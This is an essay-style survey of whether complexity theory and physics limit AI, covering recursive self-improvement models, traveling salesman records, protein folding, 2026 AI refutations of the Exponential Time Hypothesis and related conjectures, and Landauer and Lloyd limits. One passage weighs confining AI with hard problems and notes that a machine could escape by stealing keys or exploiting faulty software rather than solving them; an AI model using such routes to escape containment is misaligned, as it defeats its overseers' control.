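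Naam then supposes that the difficulty of designing intelligence also grows as the square. In the original version of his essay, he concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. One way to get this figure is to assume that designing a machine of intelligence x takes x² units of work, and that a designer of intelligence 2 can do 2 units. It could then build a machine of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. But by the same rule, the human team, with an intelligence of 1, could only have built a machine of intelligence 1, not the machine of intelligence 2 that the example starts with.

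Naam's updated version has different figures, which fit the example. The team does 4 units of work to build a machine of intelligence 2. That machine is twice as intelligent as the team, so it can do 8 units in the same time and build a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.83, a gain of about 40%. The next machine reaches about 3.36, a gain of 19%, and later ones approach but never pass 4, twice the first machine's intelligence. A reader named Paul Baumbart graphed several versions of the model, and intelligence leveled off in almost every version where difficulty grew faster than linearly.

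The leveling off depends on every machine starting from scratch and having the same amount of time. If each machine instead builds on earlier work, so that reaching intelligence x takes x² units in total, then getting from x to x + 1 takes 2x + 1 units. A machine of intelligence x does x units in each period, so each step takes about two periods, however high x gets. Intelligence then rises steadily with no ceiling, but it does not explode. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which treats such feedback more generally, also finds that growth toward infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggested.

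Naam also points to corporations, which he regards as superhuman intelligences that already work on improving themselves. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and a huge number of processors to design better processors, which then help it design the next generation. This has helped sustain Moore's law, but the doubling time has stayed roughly constant.

Naam believes that digital minds are possible, so his argument is about how fast they would improve. Even on his figures, the machines level off at four times the intelligence of the whole team that built the first one. He doubts that the first machine more intelligent than a person would come close to matching such a team, but a machine that reached that upper limit would clearly be superhuman.

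### Gwern's reconstruction

The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, sets out the assumptions that someone would need in order to get from complexity theory to the conclusion that AI will change little:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
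4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all this is true, a single AI will have only small effects. If many AIs together also have only small effects, AI as a whole will change little. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but considers each of the five assumptions questionable or false.

A task can be much easier in the cases people need to solve than in the worst case, so worst-case results don't show that most tasks are this difficult. For example, the sorting method Quicksort takes time proportional to n² on its worst inputs, where n is the number of items. Merge sort never does that badly, but programmers often prefer Quicksort because it is usually faster. An algorithm can also be faster if it only has to handle certain inputs. Any method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items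 needs about n log n comparisons in the worst case, but a program that only sorts whole numbers from 0 to 100 can count how often each one occurs, which takes time proportional to n.

People can also change the problem. A robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around a warehouse, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always read its location. In other cases an approximate answer is good enough, as in Gwern's main example, the traveling salesman problem.

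### The traveling salesman problem in practice

In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, described a way to find the shortest route without trying every one. The method builds up routes one city at a time. Among partial routes that visit the same cities and end in the same place, it keeps only the shortest. Its running time for n cities grows roughly as n² × 2^n. For 22 cities this is about two billion steps, which take a laptop seconds or minutes instead of 1,000 years.

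The method still takes exponential time, so it would be useless for a thousand cities. For larger problems, mathematicians use the structure of the particular map. According to the University of Waterloo, George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson solved a problem with 49 cities in 1954, and 52 years later the record was 85,900 points. If computing power doubled every two years over that period, it doubled 26 times, which would have added only 26 cities with a method whose running time doubles for each extra city. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better algorithms. The 85,900-point problem came from chip design at Bell Laboratories, and solving it took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes it as the largest case solved exactly.

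A more recent case, the walking tour of 81,998 South Korean bars, shows how this is possible. The number of possible routes is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes two programs. One uses heuristics to find short routes, each of which sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest route. The other calculates a lower limit on the length of any route. It starts with an easier version of the problem, in which the traveler can split in half and take two roads at once. It then adds rules that every real route satisfies, which brings the solution closer to a real route and raises the lower limit. If the lower limit reaches the length of a known route, that route is the shortest possible.

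Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the first program, had a route within 0.09% of the shortest an hour after receiving the data. He found the shortest route to the bars the next day, and it could have been used then, but proving that it was the shortest took until March 2025. The whole project took three months and about 44 years of processor time.

For larger maps, mathematicians have only approximate answers, but these are very close to the shortest route. Gwern cites a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* now lists that limit as 0.0471%, with the best route dating from October 2025. Waterloo's *gaia2079471* describes a tour of 2,079,471 stars that is at most 0.00074% longer than the shortest.

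Size alone is a poor guide to how difficult a particular case will be, so these successes do not mean that every map of this size is manageable. The Korean problem had more stops than an earlier one with 49,603 historic sites in the United States, but the American one took about five times as much processor time. The researchers wonder whether the success of their new techniques in Korea was just luck.

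### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines its function. Naam cites protein folding as one of the problems that had stayed hard despite decades of faster computers. In 1998 computer scientists proved that even in a simplified model, where the chain lies on a grid, finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Two years later DeepMind published predictions for around 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 2 is a neural network trained on well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had already measured. It also compares related proteins from different species, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together as proteins evolve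 are probably close together in the folded protein. It makes its predictions without solving the Schrödinger equation or searching through all possible shapes.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how it folds. It is less reliable for proteins that have few known relatives, switch between shapes, or have no fixed shape. It also did not provide an efficient algorithm for the NP-hard problem, but biologists did not need one, because natural proteins are unlikely to be among the hardest cases. Cells fold many proteins in less than a second, and evolution has favored chains that fold reliably.

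Naam was therefore right that the general problem is intractable, but this did not stop computers from becoming useful for the proteins biologists study. His broader point about chemistry holds up better. AlphaFold 2 learned from decades of expensive laboratory work, and where no such data exist, chemists must still choose between slow calculations and inaccurate ones.

### Are small advantages unimportant?

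Even when difficulty grows at the same rate for people and machines, one may be much faster than the other. Complexity classes ignore constant factors, such as the speed of the hardware and the efficiency of the program. Gwern notes that specialized chips and careful programming can speed up a computation by several orders of magnitude. A powerful agent can also acquire more computers, a possibility Naam's model excludes by holding the amount of computation fixed. Companies such as Google and Amazon already control millions of processor cores.

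These two replies work much better for some problems than for others. A machine that is a million times faster can handle inputs a thousand times larger if solution time grows as n², but only 20 units larger if it grows as 2^n. For problems that really do take exponential time, Gwern's argument depends mostly on avoiding the worst case, or on the value of being slightly better.

Gwern argues that being slightly better can be very valuable. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a delivery company with a profit margin of a few percent gains a major advantage if it makes its routes 1% or 2% more efficient. Small advantages also add up. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2882. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% in a single game. If we ignore draws, it would win 99.8% of five-game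 matches.

Gwern also uses brains as an example. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Each additional neuron probably brought less benefit than the one before, yet humans can do things that cats can't, such as travel to the moon. AI also has advantages that don't depend on solving larger problems. Training a person to play Go at a world-class level takes more than fifteen years, but anyone who has a program that plays that well can copy it to another computer.

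Most of these examples involve competition, where the winner gets much more than the runner-up. Outside competition, a small improvement may be worth only a little. For example, a slightly more accurate weather forecast is usually only slightly more useful. Gwern's argument shows that small differences in ability need not have small consequences, but it does not show that the consequences will be large. Gwern concludes that predicting the effects of AI from computing limits requires studying how computing power affects performance on real tasks, and how that performance affects the economy and society.

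Machines can be much better than people at a problem that is too hard for anyone to solve perfectly. This is also a weakness in the idea that hard problems will always leave work for people. Gwern quotes Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who argued that people who work on certain mathematical problems need not fear for their jobs because those problems will always be challenging for computers. In the same passage, Myhrvold acknowledged that programs play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Those games, extended to boards of any size, are also extremely difficult in the worst case.

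### Brains and the P versus NP problem

If P ≠ NP, no ordinary computer can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Aaronson points out that the same limit could plausibly apply to human brains, so it does not distinguish people from machines. It also does not rule out robots taking over the world, because they would only need better heuristics than the imperfect ones people inherited from evolution, not an efficient way to solve every NP problem.

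In his 2011 essay, Aaronson sees no reason to think that people can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Finding the prime factors of a large number is a problem in NP, so someone with that ability should be able to factor enormous numbers, but people are worse at factoring than computers.

Aaronson takes more seriously the possibility that people are better at special cases where it helps to notice a pattern. A person can easily see that 1,001 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 1,000. But given the same problem as a long logical formula, the standard programs of the time would try one arrangement of pigeons after another. Theorists have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time for such formulas. Aaronson replies that anyone who bases a case for human superiority on this has to explain why no efficient program could ever detect the pattern. One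 of his examples of a task at which people might keep an advantage was proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude has since contributed many of the decisive steps to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean checked in November 2026.

Complexity also affects what opponents of AI can claim. In principle, a computer could hold any conversation of limited length by looking up its replies in a table that covers everything the other person might say. The table would be too big for the observable universe, but it shows that passing the Turing test is not strictly impossible for a program. Aaronson concludes that an opponent must either say that a machine could pass every test and still lack real intelligence, or argue that a program that passed would need an astronomical amount of computation, either to run or to write. He thinks nobody will be able to prove the second claim for the foreseeable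 future.

The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program might exist but take exponential time to find. Evolution produced human brains without trying every possible design, which makes Kalai's suggestion less likely. But evolution had billions of years, so a slow search is harder to rule out than an impossible one.

### What hardness still rules out

Some problems take too long to solve for any intelligence that relies on ordinary computation. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in a version of chess on an n × n board takes exponential time, whether or not P = NP. On a large enough board, a machine could not always find the best move in a practical amount of time, but it could still beat every human.

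Walsh is also right that approximation has limits. Suppose we set each variable in a 3-SAT problem by tossing a coin. A condition on three different variables fails only if all three have the wrong value, which happens one time in eight, so on average seven-eighths of the conditions hold. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction higher than seven-eighths by any fixed margin, even when all the conditions can hold at once.

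The traveling salesman problem is easier to approximate when the cities are points on a flat map. Efficient algorithms can then guarantee a route as close to the shortest as we like, though the work increases as we ask for more precision. If the cost of travel between two cities can be any number, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a route that costs at most a thousand times as much as the cheapest, unless P = NP. The traveling salesman records therefore do not show that good approximations exist for every hard problem.

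Like most hardness results, these are about guarantees for every input, so heuristics may still do well in practice. Aaronson warns against assuming that they always will, since cryptographers deliberately look for problems that are hard in typical cases. He also suspects that our experience is biased, because people do not attempt searches they know to be hopeless. In an earlier article, he suggested that the impossibility of solving NP-complete problems efficiently by any physical means might one day have the same status as the second law of thermodynamics.

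Keith Adams (2026) gives these limits more weight in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a post on an investment firm's blog. He argues that debates about superintelligence rely on vague intuitions about what "smart" means, whereas hardness has an exact definition. People face hard problems everywhere, and an artificial superintelligence would face them too, however clever it was. He suggests that engineers should use such problems to confine AI, much as cryptographers protect a message by making an attacker solve a hard problem to read it.

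Adams is right that a superintelligence could not compute everything. But a hard problem can confine a machine only if the machine has to solve it to escape. Gwern observes that the US National Security Agency has usually broken into computer systems without solving the mathematical problems behind the encryption. It has stolen keys, exploited faulty software and tampered with computers while they were being shipped. Machines can also surpass people without solving the hardest problems, as the chess programs did.

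Adams also describes hardness as a matter of settled theorems, which is only partly true. The result about chess on large boards is a theorem, but the hardness of NP-complete problems depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP. In October 2026, six months after his post, an AI refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof.

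## How certain is it that the hard problems are hard?

Computer scientists have proved that some problems are hard, but for most of the hard problems people want to solve, they have only conjectured it. They have proved that the halting problem is undecidable and that some decidable problems take exponential time, but nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. In October 2026, AI systems refuted four conjectures that were more precise than P ≠ NP about how long certain problems take. Two of them had underpinned hundreds of other results. The refutations have so far had almost no effect on what computers can do in practice.

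### The time hierarchy theorem

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. This is the time hierarchy theorem. The proof resembles Turing's argument about the halting problem, with a time limit added:

1. Write a program D that takes the text of any program P and runs P on that same text for at most n² steps, where n is the length of the text.
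2. If P answers yes or no within the limit, D gives the opposite answer. If P is still running, D answers no.
3. D always finishes. Imitating another program takes extra work, but for all but the shortest texts D needs fewer than n⁴ steps.
4. Suppose some program Q gives the same answers as D but never takes more than n² steps. When D receives the text of Q, it runs Q to the end and gives the opposite answer, so the two programs disagree after all.

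D therefore solves in n⁴ steps a problem that no program can solve in n². With a limit of 2^n steps in place of n², the same argument produces a problem that takes exponential time. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem about chess depends on this result, because they proved it by showing that chess on large boards is at least as hard as any such problem.

No one has shown the same for 3-SAT or any other problem in NP. Doing so would prove that P ≠ NP. The results OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 did not change this. In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) wrote that none of them brought P versus NP closer to a solution, and that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

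### What the conjectures rested on

Fortnow and another computer scientist, Bill Gasarch, write the blog Computational Complexity. Its post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a list Gasarch wrote about two years earlier of his reasons for believing several conjectures. One reason he gave for P ≠ NP was that many people had looked for an efficient algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed, though he did not count this as mathematical evidence. He was more impressed that one such algorithm would make every problem in NP easy.

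Gasarch had less evidence for two conjectures about problems that computers already solve fairly quickly. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n whole numbers add up to zero. A well-known algorithm takes time proportional to n², and the 3SUM hypothesis is that no algorithm can lower the exponent to any fixed number below 2, such as 1.99. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network. The standard algorithm takes time proportional to n³ for n points, and the corresponding hypothesis is that no algorithm can lower the exponent to any fixed number below 3. Only about 15 to 20 other problems were known to be equivalent to each. His main argument for both hypotheses was that people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms.

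*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 5, 2026) showed that both hypotheses were false. It presented algorithms that solve 3SUM in time n^1.9992 and all-pairs shortest paths in time n^2.9995, for whole numbers of reasonable size. Both results come from a faster way to calculate selected entries in the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified it and removed its use of randomness. Vassilevska Williams had already tried the same approach with different matrix identities, and had been convinced since 2019 that some related conjectures were false.

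The improvements are tiny. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers, and the list would need about 10^376 numbers before the new algorithm took half as many steps as the old one. Both figures assume that the new algorithm is otherwise as simple as the old one, but it is more complicated.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem with n variables has 2^n possible assignments of true and false, and the obvious algorithm tries them all. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a faster algorithm from 1985 whose running time grows as about 1.62^n, or 2^(0.69n). Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, gives 2^(0.41n) as the best earlier guaranteed running time for an algorithm that does not use randomness.

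In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this progress has a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some constant c greater than zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in time 2^(cn). If ETH is true, researchers might lower the constant in the exponent from 0.41 to 0.3 or 0.1, but not arbitrarily close to zero.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, in which each condition can involve up to k variables. It states that for every ε greater than zero, there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n). When the conditions are long enough, then, no algorithm is much faster than trying every assignment. SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies P ≠ NP. The reverse implications do not follow. If the fastest algorithm for 3-SAT took time 2^√n, for example, ETH would be false but P would still not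 equal NP.

OpenAI announced a refutation of ETH on October 26, 2026. The reference list of *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) dates OpenAI's first version to October 17. Anthropic published an independent refutation within a day of the announcement. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The "o(n)" in the title means a quantity that grows more slowly than n.

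Both algorithms count all the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether there is one. They work for every fixed k, so they also refute SETH directly. Ignoring less important factors, they run in time 2^(C·n·log log n/√log n), where C is a constant. If C were 1, the exponent would be about 0.97n for a million variables, 0.66n for 2^100 variables and 0.13n for 2^10,000. As a fraction of n, the exponent shrinks toward zero, which is enough to refute ETH, but it shrinks extremely slowly.

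Lean has checked proofs of both results. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Szeider confirmed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result.

Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof within days. Kintali's gives a separate algorithm for every ε, with a running time of 2^(εn) apart from a polynomial factor. This refutes ETH, which claimed that for some ε no such algorithm exists. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore possible constructions.

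### How the algorithm works

The main idea of Anthropic's algorithm, as Majdoddin describes it, is easiest to follow when each variable occurs in only a few conditions. (An older technique called sparsification breaks any 3-SAT problem into problems of this kind.)

1. Divide the conditions into groups, and give each group its own copy of every variable it uses. For each group, record which values of its copies satisfy its conditions. A solution to the whole problem is a choice of values that satisfies every group and in which all copies of the same variable agree.
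2. Arrange the groups in a square grid. Merging the groups in each row takes care of the agreement checks within rows at little cost, and merging columns does the same for checks within columns. But a check between two groups that are in different rows and different columns remains either way.
3. Pair up these diagonal checks so that they cross, like the diagonals of a rectangle. An algebraic identity replaces each crossing pair with a sum of simpler terms, some of them negative. Each term involves only about 71% (1/√2) as many bits, counting those between rows and those between columns together.
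4. For every combination of terms, merge either the rows or the columns, whichever leaves fewer bits to check. At most about 71% of the bits then remain.
5. The merged problem has the same form as the original but fewer groups, so repeat the procedure on it, and add up the results for all the combinations.

Each round multiplies the exponent by about 0.71, so two rounds roughly halve it. But each round also roughly squares the number of groups required. Halving the exponent therefore means raising the number of groups to about the fourth power, which soon leads to problems too big for any computer.

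### How large a problem has to be

According to Anthropic's paper, its bound beats trying every assignment only when a problem has more than about 2^8000 (roughly 10^2400) conditions. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Earlier algorithms already beat trying every assignment, so a problem must be larger still before the new one beats them. For problems with as many conditions as variables, Majdoddin puts the threshold at about 10^10,200 conditions. For 3-SAT in general, it is about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables, a number with more than 600 billion digits.

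Majdoddin reduced the threshold for problems with as many conditions as variables to about 10^126 conditions by choosing the algorithm's parameters more carefully and improving some of its steps. He also calculated that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid can gain anything for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, so better constants alone will not make the method useful. OpenAI's algorithm has the same problem. Szeider worked out that it tries every assignment on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

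In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical 3-SAT programs use. These programs set variables one at a time and work out the consequences. When they reach a contradiction, they add a condition that stops them from repeating the mistake. They have no good worst-case guarantee, but they often solve very large problems from industry.

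Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, sees the episode as part of a longer history in which complexity theorists lost sight of practical problems. In 1965 the mathematician Jack Edmonds wanted a word for algorithms that work adequately in practice, and noted that the dictionary meaning of "efficient" was roughly this. Computer scientists later gave the word a precise mathematical definition, and an algorithm can now be a theoretical breakthrough without working adequately in practice. The same criticism applies to hardness, because a proof that no algorithm is efficient in the mathematical sense need not stop anyone from solving the problem well enough in practice.

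### What survives without ETH

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) argue that most results derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) need only small changes, although a *Wired* headline declared decades of computer science research "irrelevant". They suggest returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. They prove that SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because their exponent eventually exceeds any such power of n.

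Many lower bounds that follow from the older hypothesis, ETH, survive in a slightly weaker form under its replacement, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. One example is the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a flat network exactly once. ETH ruled out any algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √n, or n^0.5. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49. For most purposes the difference doesn't matter. But the replacement is also only a conjecture, and Brunner and colleagues discuss still weaker ones to fall back on if it is false.

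The new algorithms do not speed up every problem in NP, even in theory. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that they offer nothing new for the traveling salesman problem or for finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total, because rewriting these problems as 3-SAT adds enough variables to cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies a similar obstacle for several network problems whose solutions must be connected. A natural way to express connectedness for n points takes about n log n variables, and the new algorithms do not save enough time to offset the extra factor of log n.

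Not every AI result that month counted against hardness. The solutions OpenAI released on October 6 include a proof, checked in Lean, of the unique games conjecture. It implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even good approximate answers to many problems. For example, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can always cover every link in a network using fewer than about twice the smallest possible number of points. This limit now depends only on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP, whereas before October it also depended on the conjecture.

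### Attention in language models

The refutation of SETH also removed the support for a limit on AI. Most language models use a step called attention, which compares each token in a text with every other token to determine which are relevant to it. A text of n tokens requires about n² comparisons, so a text ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many.

In 2022 Feyza Duman Keles, Pruthuvi Mahesakya Wijewardena and Chinmay Hegde proved that if SETH is true, no algorithm can compute attention in much less than quadratic time, even approximately. In 2023 Alman and Zhao Song showed that the time needed to approximate attention depends on the size of the numbers in the calculation. If those numbers grow more slowly than √log n, an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in almost linear time. If they can grow as fast as √log n and SETH is true, no algorithm can be that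 accurate in time proportional to n raised to a fixed power below 2.

The orthogonal vectors problem connects 3-SAT to language models. Splitting the n variables of a k-SAT problem into two halves gives N = 2^(n/2) possible assignments for each half. Each assignment is given a vector with a 0 for every condition it satisfies and a 1 for every condition it does not. Two assignments, one from each half, form a solution exactly when no condition has a 1 in both vectors. Comparing all the pairs takes about N² = 2^n steps. An algorithm that found such a pair in N^1.9 steps would solve k-SAT in 2^(0.95n) steps, which would contradict SETH once k is large enough. Attention also compares every vector in one collection with every vector in another, so a much faster way to compute it could also speed up the search for such a pair.

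These proofs are still correct, but they now start from a false assumption, so they establish nothing about attention. The conclusion may be true anyway, as Computational Complexity points out for the consequences of ETH and SETH in general. The new k-SAT algorithms do not make attention faster, because the proofs show only that fast attention would give fast k-SAT, not the reverse. A similar hypothesis, about conditions of unlimited length, may also be able to replace SETH. Brunner and colleagues note that it is still open, and it would imply that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard when the lists are long.

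Even while SETH stood, the limit applied only to the worst-case running time of one calculation, not to how intelligent a language model could become. Engineers can also design models that leave out most of the comparisons, and no theorem about exact attention can be used to determine how well those models perform.

### Conjectured limits as evidence about machines

ETH lasted 27 years, and many experts relied on it. Anyone who had used it to predict what machines would never do would have been wrong, and machines found the refutation. When AI systems can also search for a fast algorithm, the failure of human researchers to find one is weaker evidence that none exists. P ≠ NP is a safer assumption because it is a weaker claim than ETH. To refute it, someone would have to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and the new algorithms are much slower than that.

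Even if P ≠ NP were proved, we would learn little about how capable machines can become. In 2022 Fortnow predicted that people would get most of the benefits of P = NP without losing the cryptography that depends on hard problems. At the time he thought AI was far from able to fill in the details of his informal proofs and verify them. Less than five years later, he writes in Computational Complexity, AI finds the proofs itself. Other than breaking codes, he now has trouble naming a practical use for P = NP that other methods do not already serve. AI systems have begun to do the work that Gödel described to von Neumann, and they do it without a fast general method for finding proofs.

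## How far are today's computers from the limits set by physics?

The limits discussed so far concern which problems computers can solve and how many steps the solutions take. Physics also limits how many steps a computer can take each second and sets a minimum on the heat it gives off. Today's computers are many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) short of these limits, so physics leaves room for decades of growth. The kind of chip now in use will probably reach its own limits much sooner, and growth also depends on generating enough electricity.

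### How energy limits speed

A computer takes a step by moving from one physical state to another that differs detectably from the first. In the 1990s Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that this change takes a minimum amount of time. If E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, the minimum is πħ/(2E), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. *Spacetime foam* (2008) includes a short version of the proof:

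1. Quantum mechanics describes the starting state as a combination of states with definite energies Eₙ, the lowest of which is zero. Each has a probability, and the average of the energies, weighted by these probabilities, is E.
2. Let S be the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t. It is 1 at the start and 0 once the two states are completely distinguishable. S is a complex number. Its real part is the weighted average of cos(Eₙt/ħ), and its imaginary part is minus the weighted average of sin(Eₙt/ħ).
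3. If x is zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Averaging this over all the energies shows that the real part of S is at least 1 − 2Et/(πħ), plus 2/π times the imaginary part.
4. When S is 0, both parts are 0, so 1 − 2Et/(πħ) cannot be more than 0. Therefore t is at least πħ/(2E).

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd treats each logical operation as one such change, so a component with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. The same formula applies to a whole computer, with E as its total energy. Parallel computing does not raise this limit, because dividing the energy among more components makes each one slower. One kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules (E = mc²), which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Computers at the time performed about 10^10. Lloyd calculated that Moore's law would close the gap in 250 years,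 but thought it highly unlikely to continue for that long.

Ordinary computers are much slower than physics allows, mainly because almost all of their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles. To use all of it, Lloyd's one-liter "ultimate laptop" would have to turn its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if the laptop made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the sun gives off. Light would take about a third of a nanosecond to cross it, so each bit could change billions of times before a signal arrived from the other side. Only a computer squeezed into a black hole would avoid these delays, but a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds.

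Lloyd also gives a figure for matter that stays solid. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit that could change 10^15 times per second, the computer would perform 10^40 operations per second.

Lloyd's bound rests on the assumption that each operation needs its own distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum computer for which this is false. The steps of the program correspond to points along a line, and the computer's state is a broad wave that moves along it, covering many steps at once. The wave passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however long the program is, so the number of steps per second for a given energy has no upper limit. Jordan concludes that a speed limit also requires other assumptions, such as a maximum density of information. The true limit could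 therefore be higher than Lloyd's, so this result does not help critics of Kurzweil.

### Landauer's limit and reversible computing

Lloyd's bound concerns the energy a computer contains, which it need not use up. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that a computer has to give off heat when it erases information. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 27 °C this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so a computer could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule.

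The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the difference between the two cases must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules, which we notice as heat. Many ordinary operations lose information in this way. For example, AND gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs. Landauer's limit does not apply to NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, because its input can always be worked out from its output.

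Some philosophers of physics have argued that a machine could avoid the heat release that Landauer's principle requires by running one of two routines and then returning to its starting point. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, answers that such a machine loses information when the two routines rejoin, because its state no longer shows which one it ran. He concedes that the principle is in a sense only a restatement of the second law of thermodynamics, which would make it about as secure as any limit in physics.

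Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can perform any calculation without erasing anything. It records its intermediate results so that it can undo every step. Once it has the answer, it copies the answer into blank memory, a step that loses no information. It then runs the calculation backward, which clears the record and leaves only the input and the answer. Bennett writes that a reversible program need not take much more time or memory than the original.

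In many designs, however, the heat from each step approaches zero only as the computer runs more and more slowly. The computer also has to correct errors, and correcting a bit erases its wrong value. If one operation in ten billion goes wrong, reversible computing can reduce the heat by a factor of about ten billion, but not to zero.

Engineers have achieved very little of this so far. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing reversible circuits, puts the energy of switching in an ordinary chip at about a million times Landauer's limit. Ordinary circuits lose all of that energy at each switch, so a circuit that recovered some of it would be useful long before Landauer's limit mattered. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a 2025 test chip from the startup Vaire Computing that reuses part of its energy in later operations. According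 to TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*, the chip reduces power use by around 30%. The same electricity would then do about 1.4 times as much computing, a small gain compared with the millionfold gap between ordinary chips and Landauer's limit.

### Kurzweil's "cold" computer

Kurzweil's critics object that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as it did for rabbits in Australia. In the chapter that Alan reprints, Kurzweil agrees that information technology has a ceiling, but expects the changes he predicts to come before it is reached. He describes a one-kilogram "cold" computer made of reversible components. It would have about 10^25 atoms, store 10^27 bits and perform 10^42 calculations per second, about 10^16 times as many as all the brains alive today. Letting it get hot could raise that by up to eight orders of magnitude. He concludes that the limits are "not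 very limiting", estimating that the solar system could support at least 10^70 calculations per second and the universe about 10^90.

The cold computer is a hundred times as fast as Lloyd's computer made of ordinary matter because Kurzweil assumes about a hundred bits per atom and Lloyd assumes one. Kurzweil bases his figure on the changes that take place among the atoms of an ordinary rock. Nobody knows how to make those changes do useful calculations, but his argument has a large margin for error. His threshold for the singularity is 10^35 calculations per second, which by his figures is a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Even Lloyd's lower figure for one kilogram is 100,000 times that threshold.

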